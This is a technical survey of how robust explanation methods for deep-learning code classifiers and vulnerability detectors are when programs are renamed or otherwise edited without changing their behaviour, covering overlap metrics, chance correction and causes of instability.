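# Robust explanations for deep learning code classifiers: how small edits change them and which defences have been tried

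## Code classifiers and the tools that explain their predictions

A code classifier is a neural network that assigns a label to a piece of source code, such as vulnerable or safe, the task the program performs, or the person who wrote it. The classifier gives no reasons for its label, so researchers pair it with an explainer, a method that marks the parts of the program that mattered most to the prediction. *Robin* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how fragile those marks can be. It takes a C program that compares two strings and renames its variables, for example changing the strings `a` and `b` to `S` and `shuchu` and the length `m` to `Q`. The program's behaviour did not change, and TBCNN, a classifier that sorts programs by task, gave both versions the same label. But the explainer's lists of the five most important features (here, small pieces of code) for each version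 had only one feature in common. With one shared feature out of nine distinct ones, the lists have a Jaccard overlap of 1/9, or about 0.11, where 1 would mean identical lists.

### What the classifiers take in

TBCNN identifies which exercise a program solves, and was trained on 52,000 C programs written for 104 exercises on a teaching site. Li and colleagues' reproduction of it was 96.72% accurate. The other classifier they studied, DL-CAIS, identifies a program's author. They trained it on 1,632 C++ files by 204 contestants in Google's Code Jam competition, and it was 88.24% accurate. Vulnerability detectors only classify code as flawed or not, taking either a whole function or a slice (lines from one or more functions that depend on each other's data or control flow). Explanations have their most obvious practical use here, because a developer told only that a long function is vulnerable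 still has to find the flaw.

The simplest way to represent code for a network is as a sequence of tokens, such as names, operators and brackets. VulDeePecker, an early vulnerability detector, looks for risky library calls, extracts the slice of code around each one and passes its tokens to a recurrent network, which processes them in order. Language models for code also take tokens. TBCNN instead uses the abstract syntax tree, whose nodes correspond to symbols in the programming language's grammar. It slides a small filter over the tree, much as an image network slides one over pixels.

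A third group of classifiers turns the program into a graph. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Discovery* (Ganz, Härterich and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual types. A control flow graph links statements in the order they can run, a data flow graph links the declaration of a variable to its uses, and a program dependence graph records both control and data dependencies. The paper's example is a seven-line C++ program that declares a 40-character buffer `buf`, reads user input into it and prints it. In the data flow graph, edges run from the declaration of `buf` to the line that reads the input and the line that prints it. A graph neural network (GNN) gives each node a vector of numbers. Over several rounds, it updates each node's vector using the vectors of its neighbours, then pools the result into one score.

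The classifier's representation of code limits what an explainer can mark. With a token classifier, it can mark one occurrence of `buf` and not another. With a graph classifier, it may mark a dependency between two statements, which must be converted into lines before a reviewer can use it. Ganz and colleagues make this conversion by passing each edge's score to the nodes at its ends.

### How the explainers work

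Gradient methods need the trained network with its weights, the program as a list of numbers, and the predicted label. They calculate how fast the label's score would change if each number changed slightly, and return that rate as the number's attribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows how this can fail with a network of one variable, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets an attribution of zero even though it alone determines the output.

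Their remedy is Integrated Gradients. It picks a neutral baseline input x′, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input x, averages the gradients of the score F along the way, and multiplies by the distance covered:

attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with x′ = 0 and x = 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The integral is therefore ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the change in the output. The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. The baseline is awkward for code. A black image is still an image, but Ganz and colleagues used a baseline with every node's features set to zero, which doesn't correspond to any possible program.

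Local surrogates need no access to the network's insides. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced for any classifier, works roughly as follows for a text or a program:

1. Describe the input as a list of words or tokens, each present or absent.
2. Make many altered copies by dropping random subsets of them.
3. Ask the classifier to score every copy.
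4. Give more weight to the copies closest to the original.
5. Fit a linear model with at most K non-zero weights to those scores, and report the weights as attributions.

The linear model approximates the classifier only near this one input. LIME also treats features as independent, which suits code badly because a bracket or an argument means little without its neighbours. In *LEMNA*, Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) replaced the single linear model with a mixture of several, which can follow a curved decision boundary, and added a penalty (the fused lasso) that pushes adjacent features towards similar weights. They built it for security tasks such as finding where functions start in binary code. Both methods draw random samples, and Li and colleagues point out that two runs on the same unedited program may therefore select different features as important.

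An explainer can also work without a surrogate, by deleting features and measuring how the score changes. Zou and colleagues (2021) do this for vulnerability detectors in *Interpreting Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detector Predictions Based on Heuristic Searching*. Their method alters tokens in a slice, searches for the combinations that change the prediction most, then trains a decision tree on those tokens and extracts readable rules from it. Li and colleagues adapted this explainer for the string-comparison program.

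Program reduction looks for a small part of a program that is enough for the classifier to give the same label. It adapts delta debugging, a technique for shrinking a failing test case, by removing a chunk of the program, keeping the removal if the label stays the same, and repeating until nothing more can be removed. The result is a short program with no scores attached. Deletion instead finds code the prediction needs, so the two methods can disagree. If either of two lines would be enough to trigger the label, deleting one at a time makes both look unimportant, whereas reduction keeps whichever line it tries to remove second. With any method that deletes code, the classifier's score may mean little, because a program with missing code is an out-of-distribution input, unlike anything in the training data.

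Some explanations use a network's attention weights, which set how much each token draws on every other token. *AutoFocus* (2019) uses them to rate and display the importance of code elements, on the hypothesis that the weights reflect each element's effect on the output. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, has many layers of attention weights. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) explains a text sentiment classifier with attention rollout, which combines these layers into one distribution over the input tokens. The method is fast, but it only works on classifiers with attention layers, and a high weight shows where the network gathered information without showing that the information changed the label.

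*GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) explains a trained graph neural network's prediction for a single graph. It gives every edge an adjustable weight between 0 and 1 and tunes the weights by gradient descent so that the masked graph still yields the predicted label. A penalty on the total weight pushes most weights towards zero, and the tool drops those edges and returns the small subgraph that remains. *Vulnerability Detection with Fine-Grained Interpretations* (Li, Wang and Nguyen, 2021) builds GNNExplainer into a detector called IVDetect. The paper's running example is a Linux kernel function that fetches the same user data twice and wrongly treats the data as unchanged in between. The subgraph covers lines 13–15, 22–23 and 25–27 of the listing, which include the faulty statements on lines 23 and 27.

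PGExplainer, introduced in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), has nearly the same objective but trains one small network on many graphs at once instead of tuning a separate mask for each graph. The network takes the vectors of the two nodes that an edge connects and outputs the edge's weight. After training, it scores the edges of a new graph without further fitting.

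LIME, LEMNA, the method of Zou and colleagues and GNNExplainer all solve a new problem for every program, so nothing makes them explain a program and its renamed copy in the same way. An explainer with shared parameters, such as PGExplainer or the one that Robin trains, can learn from many programs together, so its designers can reward it for giving equivalent programs the same explanation. It is also much faster. On DL-CAIS, Li and colleagues timed LEMNA at about 17 seconds per program, LIME at 62 and the method of Zou and colleagues at 166, against 1.7 milliseconds for their own explainer once trained. However, such an explainer must first be trained, and it presumably gives worse explanations for programs unlike those it was trained on.

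Gradients and attention weights match neither description. Computing them involves no fitting, so with a fixed baseline and no added noise, any instability in them comes from the classifier.

### Explainers for current code language models

The older explainers are still in use. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Classify Pull Request-Issue Alignments* (2026), which concerns whether a proposed code change matches the issue it is meant to address, presents LIME, Integrated Gradients and SHAP as the background methods. SHAP uses an idea from game theory to calculate a feature's attribution as the average change in the output when that feature joins each possible subset of the others. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so in practice SHAP uses a sample of them.

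Developers who can use a model only through a company's interface usually cannot see its gradients or attention weights, so they need explanation methods that change the input and compare outputs. A recent example is FeatureSHAP, presented in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). A splitter divides the input into units larger than tokens (for source code, the method's declaration and its top-level statements), a modifier removes some of them, and a comparator measures how much the model's new output differs from the original. The method then uses Shapley values to estimate how much each unit contributed to the output. Grouping 200 tokens into 8 units cuts the number of possible subsets from 2²⁰⁰ to 256. Vitale and colleagues tested FeatureSHAP on Qwen2.5-Coder and GPT-4.1-nano for code generation and code summarisation,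 but not for classification, so any claim that it helps explain vulnerability labels is an extrapolation.

Two papers from October 2026 study related but different questions. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) examines how well a variable's role can be recovered from a model's internal activity when the source code changes. This concerns what the model represents, not which line drove a given label. *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) feeds written explanations into a detector alongside the code, raising its F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) from 69.9% to 77.2%. Unlike attributions, which explain a prediction, these explanations are part of the detector's input.

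### Three ways for an explanation to be good

Suppose a classifier labels the buffer program vulnerable. The flaw is the line `cin >> buf;`, because input longer than the buffer overruns it.

Localisation accuracy is high if the explainer marks the flawed line. Fidelity is high if it marks whatever the classifier relied on, which may be something else. For example, if a classifier has learned that short programs printing the word "result" tend to be flawed, a faithful explainer would mark the printing line. It would then score badly on localisation because the classifier relied on the wrong feature. Explanation robustness is high if the marks stay in place when someone renames `buf` to `data` and the label does not change. Robustness alone does not make an explainer useful, since one that always marked the first line of every program would be perfectly robust.

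Researchers usually measure an explanation's fidelity by keeping or deleting the features it marks as important. Li and colleagues keep only those features and count how often the predicted label stays the same. Ganz and colleagues delete the top-ranked nodes and measure how far accuracy falls. Neither test uses the true location of the flaw, so an explainer can score high on fidelity and still miss most of the lines that trigger the flaw. In *Beyond Fidelity*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran GNNExplainer on IVDetect with SARD, a public collection of programs with known flaws. Fidelity ranged from 74% to 92%, but the explainer covered only 7% to 64% of the flaw-triggering lines. IVDetect's developers had reported a better figure, with flawed statements among the top five in 67% of cases, but they used different data and a different measure.

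Some of that gap does seem to come from the classifiers. When Cheng and colleagues repaired vulnerable programs by hand, the detectors still flagged a significant portion of the repaired programs as vulnerable, but raised fewer false alarms on the original patches. One would expect this if the detectors had learned how flawed and patched samples tend to look, but little about the flaw itself.

### Edits that keep a program's meaning

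Testing robustness requires edits that change a program's text but not its behaviour. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) collects 121 such edits from 45 studies.

| Kind of edit | Share of studies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | 86.5% | `test_counter` becomes `Bq41wD71` |
| Dead code | 64.5% | insert `if (false) { ... }` |
| Control flow | 58% | a `for` loop becomes a `while` loop |
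| Data | about half | `int b = 8` becomes `int b = 2 * 4` |
| Small syntax changes | 36% | `a += b` becomes `a = a + b` |
| Functions | 24.5% | `c = a + b` becomes `c = add(a, b)` |
| Comments | under 10% | delete, add or move a comment |
| Library calls | 6% | C input and output calls become their C++ equivalents |

Renaming alone covers 15 edits. A new name can be a random string, a template such as `var1`, a name from another program, a near-synonym, or a name that an algorithm chose because it disturbs the model most. Results for one kind of renaming may not hold for another. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) adds partial loop unrolling for Python, which moves the last one or two passes of a `while` loop to after the loop.

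A few entries in the collection fit the definition only loosely. Several studies insert print statements, which change what the program outputs even if they leave its logic alone. The larger limitation is that all 45 studies used the edits to check whether a model's output remains stable. Asgari and colleagues list explainability among the properties that this kind of testing has yet to explore properly.

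## How much explanations change when code is edited

The most direct evidence comes from Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreters for GNN-Based Vulnerability Detection*. They edited vulnerable functions without changing their behaviour and compared the parts of the code that six explainers marked before and after. Renaming the variables alone brought the average overlap below 61% for every explainer. How bad that is depends on how overlap is measured and on what an explainer that marked code at random would score.

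### Counting the overlap

Let A be the set of lines an explainer marks in the original program, and B the set it marks in the edited one. The Jaccard overlap divides the number of lines in both sets by the number in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Dice overlap divides the number of shared lines by the average size of the two sets:

D = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Both measures run from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical sets). Since D = 2J / (1 + J), they always rank pairs of sets in the same order, but Dice is higher for any partial overlap. The lists for the string-comparison program, whose Jaccard overlap was 0.11, have a Dice overlap of 0.2.

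Hu and colleagues use the Dice coefficient to compare explanations. Their running example is a 22-line C function from an image decoder, which Devign, a GNN vulnerability detector, flags as vulnerable. Line 11 stores a new page height in a signed integer that can become negative. When it does, the size check on line 13 fails, so the program doesn't enlarge the page buffer and line 19 writes past its end.

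PGExplainer marks lines 1, 4, 5, 10, 11, 14, 15 and 19 of the original function. After the renaming, it marks lines 1, 2, 4, 10, 11, 14, 15 and 19. The two lists share seven lines, so Dice is 14/16 (0.875) and Jaccard is 7/9 (0.78). GNNExplainer marks lines 1, 2, 4, 10, 11, 15 and 21 before the renaming and lines 4, 5, 10, 11, 13, 15 and 21 after it. These lists share five lines, so Dice is 10/14 (0.71) and Jaccard is 5/9 (0.56). The renaming slightly improves GNNExplainer's explanation, because the new list includes the failed check on line 13.

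The study covers four more explainers. GNN-LRP and DeepLIFT pass the prediction score back through the network layer by layer, dividing it among the inputs. GradCAM uses gradients to weight the features in the network's last layers, and SubgraphX searches for a single connected piece of the graph that accounts for the prediction. The same calculation for all six gives:

| Explainer | Lines before | Lines after | Shared | Dice | Jaccard |
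|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | 8 | 8 | 7 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| DeepLIFT | 11 | 10 | 9 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| GNN-LRP | 10 | 9 | 8 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| SubgraphX | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| GradCAM | 9 | 9 | 7 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| GNNExplainer | 7 | 7 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.56 |

The lists are long for such a short function, so these numbers are less reassuring than they look. Hu and colleagues calculated the averages using only the top 20% of each graph's nodes, and those overlaps were much lower.

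### Six explainers on four detectors

The functions came from Big-Vul, a collection of 11,834 vulnerable and 253,096 non-vulnerable functions from 348 open-source projects. Hu and colleagues trained four graph-based detectors (DeepWukong, Devign, IVDetect and Reveal) on the vulnerable functions and their non-vulnerable counterparts. The detectors' F1 scores were only 62% to 65%, and nearly half of the functions they flagged were not vulnerable.

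For the edits, the researchers used CloneGen, a tool with 15 kinds of code transformation. They made four copies of each vulnerable function, each with more edits stacked on top:

- **1 edit:** rename all variables.
- **5 edits:** also rewrite loops and if-else statements.
- **10 edits:** also rewrite switch statements, logical expressions and increments.
- **15 edits:** also change constants and definitions, insert junk code, reorder independent statements, and delete statements such as `printf()`.

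Deleting a `printf()` changes what a program outputs, so the copy with 15 edits preserves meaning only loosely.

For each detector, they kept a function only if the detector correctly flagged the original and all four copies, so a change of label cannot account for a change in the explanation. This filter also removes the functions whose predictions were easiest to change. If those functions also have less stable explanations, which seems likely, the published averages slightly overstate how stable the explainers are.

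PGExplainer did best, with overlaps just over 60% after renaming and above 35% after 15 edits. GNNExplainer did worst on every detector, with overlaps below 25% after renaming and below 10% after 15 edits. Overlap also varied by detector. DeepLIFT reached about 60% on IVDetect, about ten points more than on the other three.

The first ten edits made little difference beyond the renaming. Dice fell sharply with the last five, which add and remove nodes in the program's graph. Part of that fall comes from the change in graph size. If junk code increases a graph from 100 nodes to 150, the top 20% grows from 20 nodes to 30. Even if the explainer still marks all 20 of the old nodes, Dice cannot exceed 40/50, or 0.8.

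Hu and colleagues also compared the explainers with one another on the same unedited functions. Average agreement was below 35% on all four detectors, and below 25% on Reveal. Switching explainers would therefore change more of the highlighted code than renaming every variable and keeping PGExplainer.

### What random marks would score

Suppose we independently pick two random sets of k nodes from a program's n nodes. Each node in the second set has a k/n chance of being in the first, so the expected number of shared nodes is k²/n. Both sets have k nodes, so their expected Dice overlap is k/n. If each set contains 20% of the nodes, the expected Dice overlap is 0.2, which corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of about 0.11.

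GNNExplainer's score of less than 25% after renaming is therefore close to what random marking would produce, and so is the agreement of less than 25% between explainers on Reveal. Agreement also rose slowly as Hu and colleagues let the explainers mark more nodes, but chance alone would raise it from 0.01 when 1% of the nodes are marked to 0.2 when 20% are marked.

People who study feature selection, the choice of which input variables to give a model, met this problem earlier. *A novel evaluation methodology for supervised Feature Ranking algorithms* (2022) lists correction for chance among the properties that researchers want from a stability measure. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, proposed an index that has it. For two sets of size k that share r features out of n, *A Hybrid Ensemble Feature Selection Design for Candidate Biomarkers Discovery* (2021) gives the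 formula as

I = (rn − k²) / (k(n − k))

Dividing the numerator and denominator by kn turns this into (D − k/n) / (1 − k/n), which is the overlap above chance as a share of the maximum possible. Random marks score 0 on average, and identical marks score 1. PGExplainer's 60% after renaming becomes 0.5, and GNNExplainer's 25% becomes 0.06. The 35% maximum agreement between explainers becomes 0.19.

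Correcting for chance overlap can make a large difference for a single function, as the image decoder example shows. All six explainers' marks fall on the same 12 lines, since the rest are mostly comments, blank lines and closing brackets. Two random picks of eight lines from these 12 have an expected Dice overlap of 0.67, so PGExplainer's score falls from 0.875 to 0.63 after correction. GNNExplainer's falls from 0.71 to 0.31. Its result for this function is no evidence of robustness, because two random picks of seven lines would share at least five about 31% of the time.

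*Rewired or Gated?* (2026), which compares the internal components that different versions of a language model rely on, applies this test to every overlap it reports. A Jaccard overlap of 0.54 between its top-ten lists is significant, while GNNExplainer's 0.56 on the decoder function is not, because the paper's lists come from a far larger pool.

After 15 edits, GNNExplainer's overlap is less than 10%, below the 20% expected by chance. A likely reason is that the chance calculation assumes every node has a counterpart in the other version, whereas marks on inserted junk code or deleted statements cannot match anything. If only half of the nodes had a counterpart in an edited graph of the same size, random marks would overlap by 10%. The figures for 15 edits therefore need a separate baseline, and PGExplainer's 35% may be further above chance than it looks.

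### Running the explainer twice on the same program

LIME, LEMNA and SHAP draw random samples, so the features they highlight can change even when the code does not. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) measured this variation in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*. They ran six explainers three times on the same inputs to four security classifiers, including VulDeePecker, and calculated the share of top-ranked features that any two runs had in common. For two lists of equal length, this share equals the Dice coefficient. They compared the top 10 features for every classifier except one Android malware classifier with very long inputs, for which they used the top 50.

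Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that GNN-LRP adapts to graphs) gave identical results every time they were run on the same code. On VulDeePecker, the overlap between runs in the ten most important tokens was 0.446 for LIME, 0.440 for SHAP and 0.416 for LEMNA, so more than half of those tokens changed from one run to the next.

VulDeePecker also replaces variable names with placeholders such as `VAR0` before passing the code to its network, so renaming a variable should not change the network's input. Running LIME before and after the renaming would still give an overlap of only about 0.45 between the two explanations, and someone might wrongly attribute the difference to the renaming.

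The remedy is to run the explainer at least twice on the unedited program and treat the overlap between those runs as the most to expect after an edit. Only a further drop on the edited program counts against the explainer's robustness to edits. *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms* (Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown, 2018) defines stability to cover both changes in the data and a method's own randomness. For code, the two need to be measured separately, because more sampling might remove the randomness but would not stop a classifier from reacting to variable names.

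Hu and colleagues report no such reruns. This matters most for GNNExplainer, which Ganz and colleagues list among the explainers that vary between runs, along with PGExplainer, Graph-LRP and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input). GNNExplainer starts every program's mask at random, whereas PGExplainer, once trained, can score the original and edited code with the same network, so its randomness need not affect the comparison. Some of the gap between the two explainers may come from this difference. Fixing the random seed would make the reruns identical but only hide the problem, since another seed could still give different marks.

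Scores for repeated runs also need correcting for chance. LIME scores 0.446 on both VulDeePecker and Mimicus+, a classifier of PDF files. VulDeePecker reads 50 tokens, so the score expected by chance for a top ten is 0.2, or more for snippets shorter than 50 tokens. Mimicus+ reads 135 features, so its chance score is 0.07. After correction, LIME scores 0.31 on VulDeePecker and 0.40 on Mimicus+.

### Explainers that always mark the same thing

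Neither reruns nor a correction for chance will detect an explainer that ignores the program. One that always marked the first few lines would score perfectly on a rerun, on Kuncheva's index and after any renaming. *Can We Trust Your Explanations?* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2020), a study of Android malware classifiers, makes this point with an example from image recognition. An edge detector outlines the shapes in a picture without using any classifier, so as an "explainer" it would look extremely stable and robust.

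Ganz and colleagues tested twelve explainers on three GNN vulnerability detectors. They deleted each edge of the code graph with a given probability and measured what share of the top 10% of nodes stayed the same. They repeated this at five probabilities between 0.005 and 0.75 and reported the area under the curve. Because the curve covers only that range, an explainer whose top nodes never changed would score about 0.745. Nodes chosen at random scored 0.07 to 0.08, as expected from an average overlap of 0.1.

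Integrated Gradients came out best, at 0.71 to 0.72 on all three detectors, which is nearly the maximum. But on the ReVeal detector eight other explainers scored 0.71. For seven of them (all except Graph-LRP), two more measurements make that figure look much less impressive:

- Ganz and colleagues compared the types of node that each explainer marked in vulnerable and in safe code. For these seven explainers the difference was 0.00.
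- Deleting the nodes that the seven ranked highest hurt the detector less than deleting random nodes did (0.10 against 0.18, where higher is better).

Ganz and colleagues found that explainers with so little difference between the classes put most of their weight on the root nodes of the syntax tree. Every program has these nodes, so the explanations changed little, but they give a reviewer almost no information about the code. Removing the root nodes lowered the detectors' accuracy by only 8, 5 and 0 percent, so the detectors apparently did not depend on them much.

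This may also explain a conflict with the results of Hu and colleagues. GNNExplainer was close to chance in their experiment, but it scored 0.49 to 0.58 in the tests by Ganz and colleagues, at least as good as PGExplainer on every detector. Graph-specific explainers also gave root nodes the largest share of the weight, which would raise the overlap. The tests differ too, because Ganz and colleagues deleted edges at random, which damages the graph in ways that no edit to a working program would, and their measure does not require the label to stay the same. The result from Hu and colleagues is the better guide to what happens when someone renames a variable.

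Fan and colleagues deal with constant explanations by subtraction. They take the average Dice overlap between an app and other apps that the classifier assigns to the same malware family, then subtract the average overlap with apps from other families. An explainer that always marked the same features would get 1 − 1 = 0. On a dataset with 36 families, using the top five of 295 features, the results were:

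| Explainer | Same family | Other families | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.84 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| SHAP | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Anchor | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| LORE | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| LEMNA | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

Anchor and LORE output if-then rules instead of scores. In one case, LORE's rules for two apps in the same family had no features in common, while its rules for two apps from different families had an overlap of 0.8. But apps in the same family are still different programs, so some of the low overlaps within families may reflect real differences between them. Such differences could not explain a low overlap between a program and a renamed copy of it.

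The same kind of control would work for edits. A tester could include copies of a program that change its behaviour alongside copies that preserve it, and check that the explanation changes when the behaviour does. *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (2026) does this for explanations in words, collecting equal numbers of them for equivalent and non-equivalent versions of a program. As another safeguard, Fan and colleagues test fidelity by flipping the values of the features an explanation marks and checking whether the label changes, which would rarely happen if the marks were arbitrary.

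An explanation that never changes can still be correct. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), LIME named the same top feature for nearly every wine in a wine-quality dataset across 27 models, and so got a perfect agreement score. The paper takes the score to show that the explanations did not disagree, not that they were right, but allows that the feature may really have dominated in all 27 models. Conversely, *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) points out that if a model is too sensitive to its input, a faithful explanation has to change with the input. Perfect overlap is therefore the wrong target for a classifier that reacts to variable names.

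### Changing the classifier instead of the program

Several of these studies also measure stability across models by keeping the program fixed and replacing the classifier with a similar one. Papers often call this just "stability", but Warnecke and colleagues use that word for consistency across reruns on an unchanged classifier.

Hu and colleagues retrained each detector with different settings. For Devign, they doubled the batch size, enlarged the vectors that represent the code from 200 to 256 numbers, cut the GNN layers from six to four and replaced the final classification function. F1 scores changed by less than five points. In the decoder example, PGExplainer marked eight lines for the original Devign and six of those lines for the retrained version, a Dice overlap of 12/14, or 0.86.

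The explainers ranked differently in this test. SubgraphX came first, with around 80% on three of the four detectors, while GNN-LRP, DeepLIFT and GNNExplainer averaged less than 40%. Hu and colleagues attribute this to what each method depends on. Gradient and decomposition methods calculate their scores from the network's weights, so the scores change when the weights do, whereas renaming a variable doesn't affect the weights. SubgraphX alters the graph and observes the output, and because it only selects connected subgraphs, it is less sensitive to small changes in the model. PGExplainer learns from the whole training set, which makes it more stable in both tests.

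GNNExplainer fits this account poorly, because it also works by altering the graph but its average score was among the lowest. Hu and colleagues say it exaggerates noise because it fits a new mask to each program, but they do not explain why it scored 100% on IVDetect.

Fan and colleagues made a much smaller change. They compared random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, of 98, 99, 100 and 101 trees. Explanations from LIME and SHAP had an overlap of around 0.85 across the forests, while LEMNA's averaged less than 0.4. Fan and colleagues attribute the differences to the explainers, because the forests had nearly the same ten most informative features. This is plausible for LEMNA, and the change of forest may hardly have mattered, since Warnecke and colleagues never measured an overlap above 0.42 for it even when the model stayed the same.

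LIME's results are harder to reconcile. It scored 0.85 across different forests in one study but less than 0.5 on a single unchanged network in the other. The number of random samples may explain the difference, since Warnecke and colleagues gave LIME only 500 per input. The number of features doesn't explain it, because Mimicus+ has fewer features than the malware forests.

Warnecke and colleagues trained substitute networks to imitate two of their classifiers, then used LRP to explain both the originals and the substitutes. The ten top-ranked features overlapped by about 0.7 for an Android malware classifier and 0.55 for Mimicus+. Since LRP always gives the same explanation for the same network, the whole difference must come from the networks.

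It's debatable whether low stability across models is a fault. Fan and colleagues argue that an explainer should give the same answer for similar models if it captures the real reason for a prediction. But two detectors with the same F1 score can rely on different parts of the code, and a faithful explainer would then have to mark different lines for each. Stability under variable renaming is a narrower question, because only the input changes, not the classifier.

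### Current code language models

Nobody seems to have published the same measurement for the language models people now use on code. That would mean measuring how much token or line attributions overlap before and after meaning-preserving edits that leave the label unchanged. Work from 2025 and 2026 comes close in several ways.

In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025) use meaning-preserving edits but track a model's internal concepts rather than its attributions. They group the vectors that a model computes for tokens into 350 clusters, one of which might hold mathematical functions such as `abs`, `max` and `floor`. They then measure how much the clusters change when the code is edited. The average on their sensitivity index was 0.288, which they take as a sign of stability. The result is limited evidence of what a reviewer would see,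 because the clusters could stay stable while the explanation of a given prediction shifted from one token to another.

Vitale and colleagues inserted irrelevant material into the input and found that FeatureSHAP mostly gave it no credit. The median attribution to the inserted material was zero for all four models, in both code generation and code summarisation, and the averages were several times lower than a random baseline. This is encouraging for edits that add junk code, but the results do not show whether the attributions to the rest of the program stayed the same.

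*Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (2025) applies attention weights, Integrated Gradients and a version of LRP for transformers to vulnerability detectors. The resulting scores could be compared between a program and its edited copies, but the paper's aim is to test whether they find the flawed lines.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) measures stability across models, though on English text rather than code. It ranks the tokens of ten test sentences by the attention they receive in ten variants of a language model. The average rank correlation between variants was 0.637, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and the order of 14.5% of neighbouring token pairs was unstable after fine-tuning. The paper calls this result preliminary. Ten sentences is a small sample, and program tokens may behave differently from English words.

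## Why a harmless edit can change an explanation

A harmless edit can change an explanation for several unrelated reasons, even when the predicted label stays the same. Some come from how the explainer works, one from what the classifier has learned, and one partly from how people compare the explanations from before and after the edit. These causes need different fixes, and more than one can affect the same program.

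### The gradient can jump when the output does not

A network built from ReLUs is piecewise linear. Its output is continuous, but its gradient changes abruptly where two linear pieces meet. For example, a network can compute f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂) with one ReLU, as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). This function could represent a detector that looks for two warning signs and scores a program by the stronger one. The gradient is (1, 0) at (1.00, 0.99) and (0, 1) at (0.99, 1.00). Changing each input by 0.01 therefore moves all the credit from the first feature to the second, while the output stays at 1.00.

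Integrated Gradients is no more stable here. With a baseline of (0, 0), the straight line to (1.00, 0.99) stays in the region where x₁ is larger, so the attributions are (1, 0). For the other point, they are (0, 1). Shapley values change much less, from (0.505, 0.495) to (0.495, 0.505). But a reviewer who sees only the top feature would still see a different one for each point, because a top-k list can change whenever two scores are close.

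The general argument comes from Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*. All the inputs that give the same output lie on a surface, and the gradient at any point is perpendicular to that surface. If a small step along the surface turns the gradient sharply, the surface must be strongly curved there. For max(x₁, x₂), the inputs with output 1 form an L shape with its corner at (1, 1), and the gradient turns by 90 degrees there.

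To put a limit on the change, Dombrowski and colleagues replace each ReLU with a rounded version, softplus(x) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βx)), which gets closer to a ReLU as β grows. They then prove that

‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, p₀) ≤ βC · d(p, p₀)

Here p and p₀ are two nearby inputs with the same output, h is the gradient scaled to length 1, and d is the length of the shortest path between the inputs along the surface. λ is the largest curvature in the neighbourhood, and C depends on the network's weights. With β = 1, the gradients in the example are almost the same, at (0.5025, 0.4975) and (0.4975, 0.5025). With β = 1,000, they return to nearly (1, 0) and (0, 1). This difference is why smoothing is a candidate remedy. The path along a curved surface can also be much longer than the straight line between two inputs, so inputs that look almost identical may have very different gradients.

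Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, state that a ReLU network's prediction is piecewise linear, but its gradient-based attributions are piecewise constant. For a typical input, some change of size ε alters the prediction by at most the order of ε but alters the attribution substantially. They summarise this from constructions in earlier papers and do not prove it themselves. They also describe "gradient shattering", in which the gradients of deep networks vary so fast from one input to the next that they resemble white noise.

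It is less clear how much of this carries over to code. Dombrowski and colleagues worked with images and searched for changes that moved the explanation, whereas a developer who renames a variable isn't trying to change the explanation. But renaming replaces a token's whole vector with another, which is rarely a small step and probably crosses many linear pieces at once. A bound that grows with distance therefore guarantees little for a renamed program, even on a fairly smooth network.

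### Fitting an explanation to one program

Explainers that fit an explanation to each program separately, such as GNNExplainer, LIME and LEMNA, can pick up incidental features of that program. Bajaj, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks*, argue that optimising an explanation for one input "can easily overfit noise". They instead derive explanations from decision boundaries that many similar graphs share. Li and colleagues cite this argument and give such overfitting as the main reason explanations of code are fragile.

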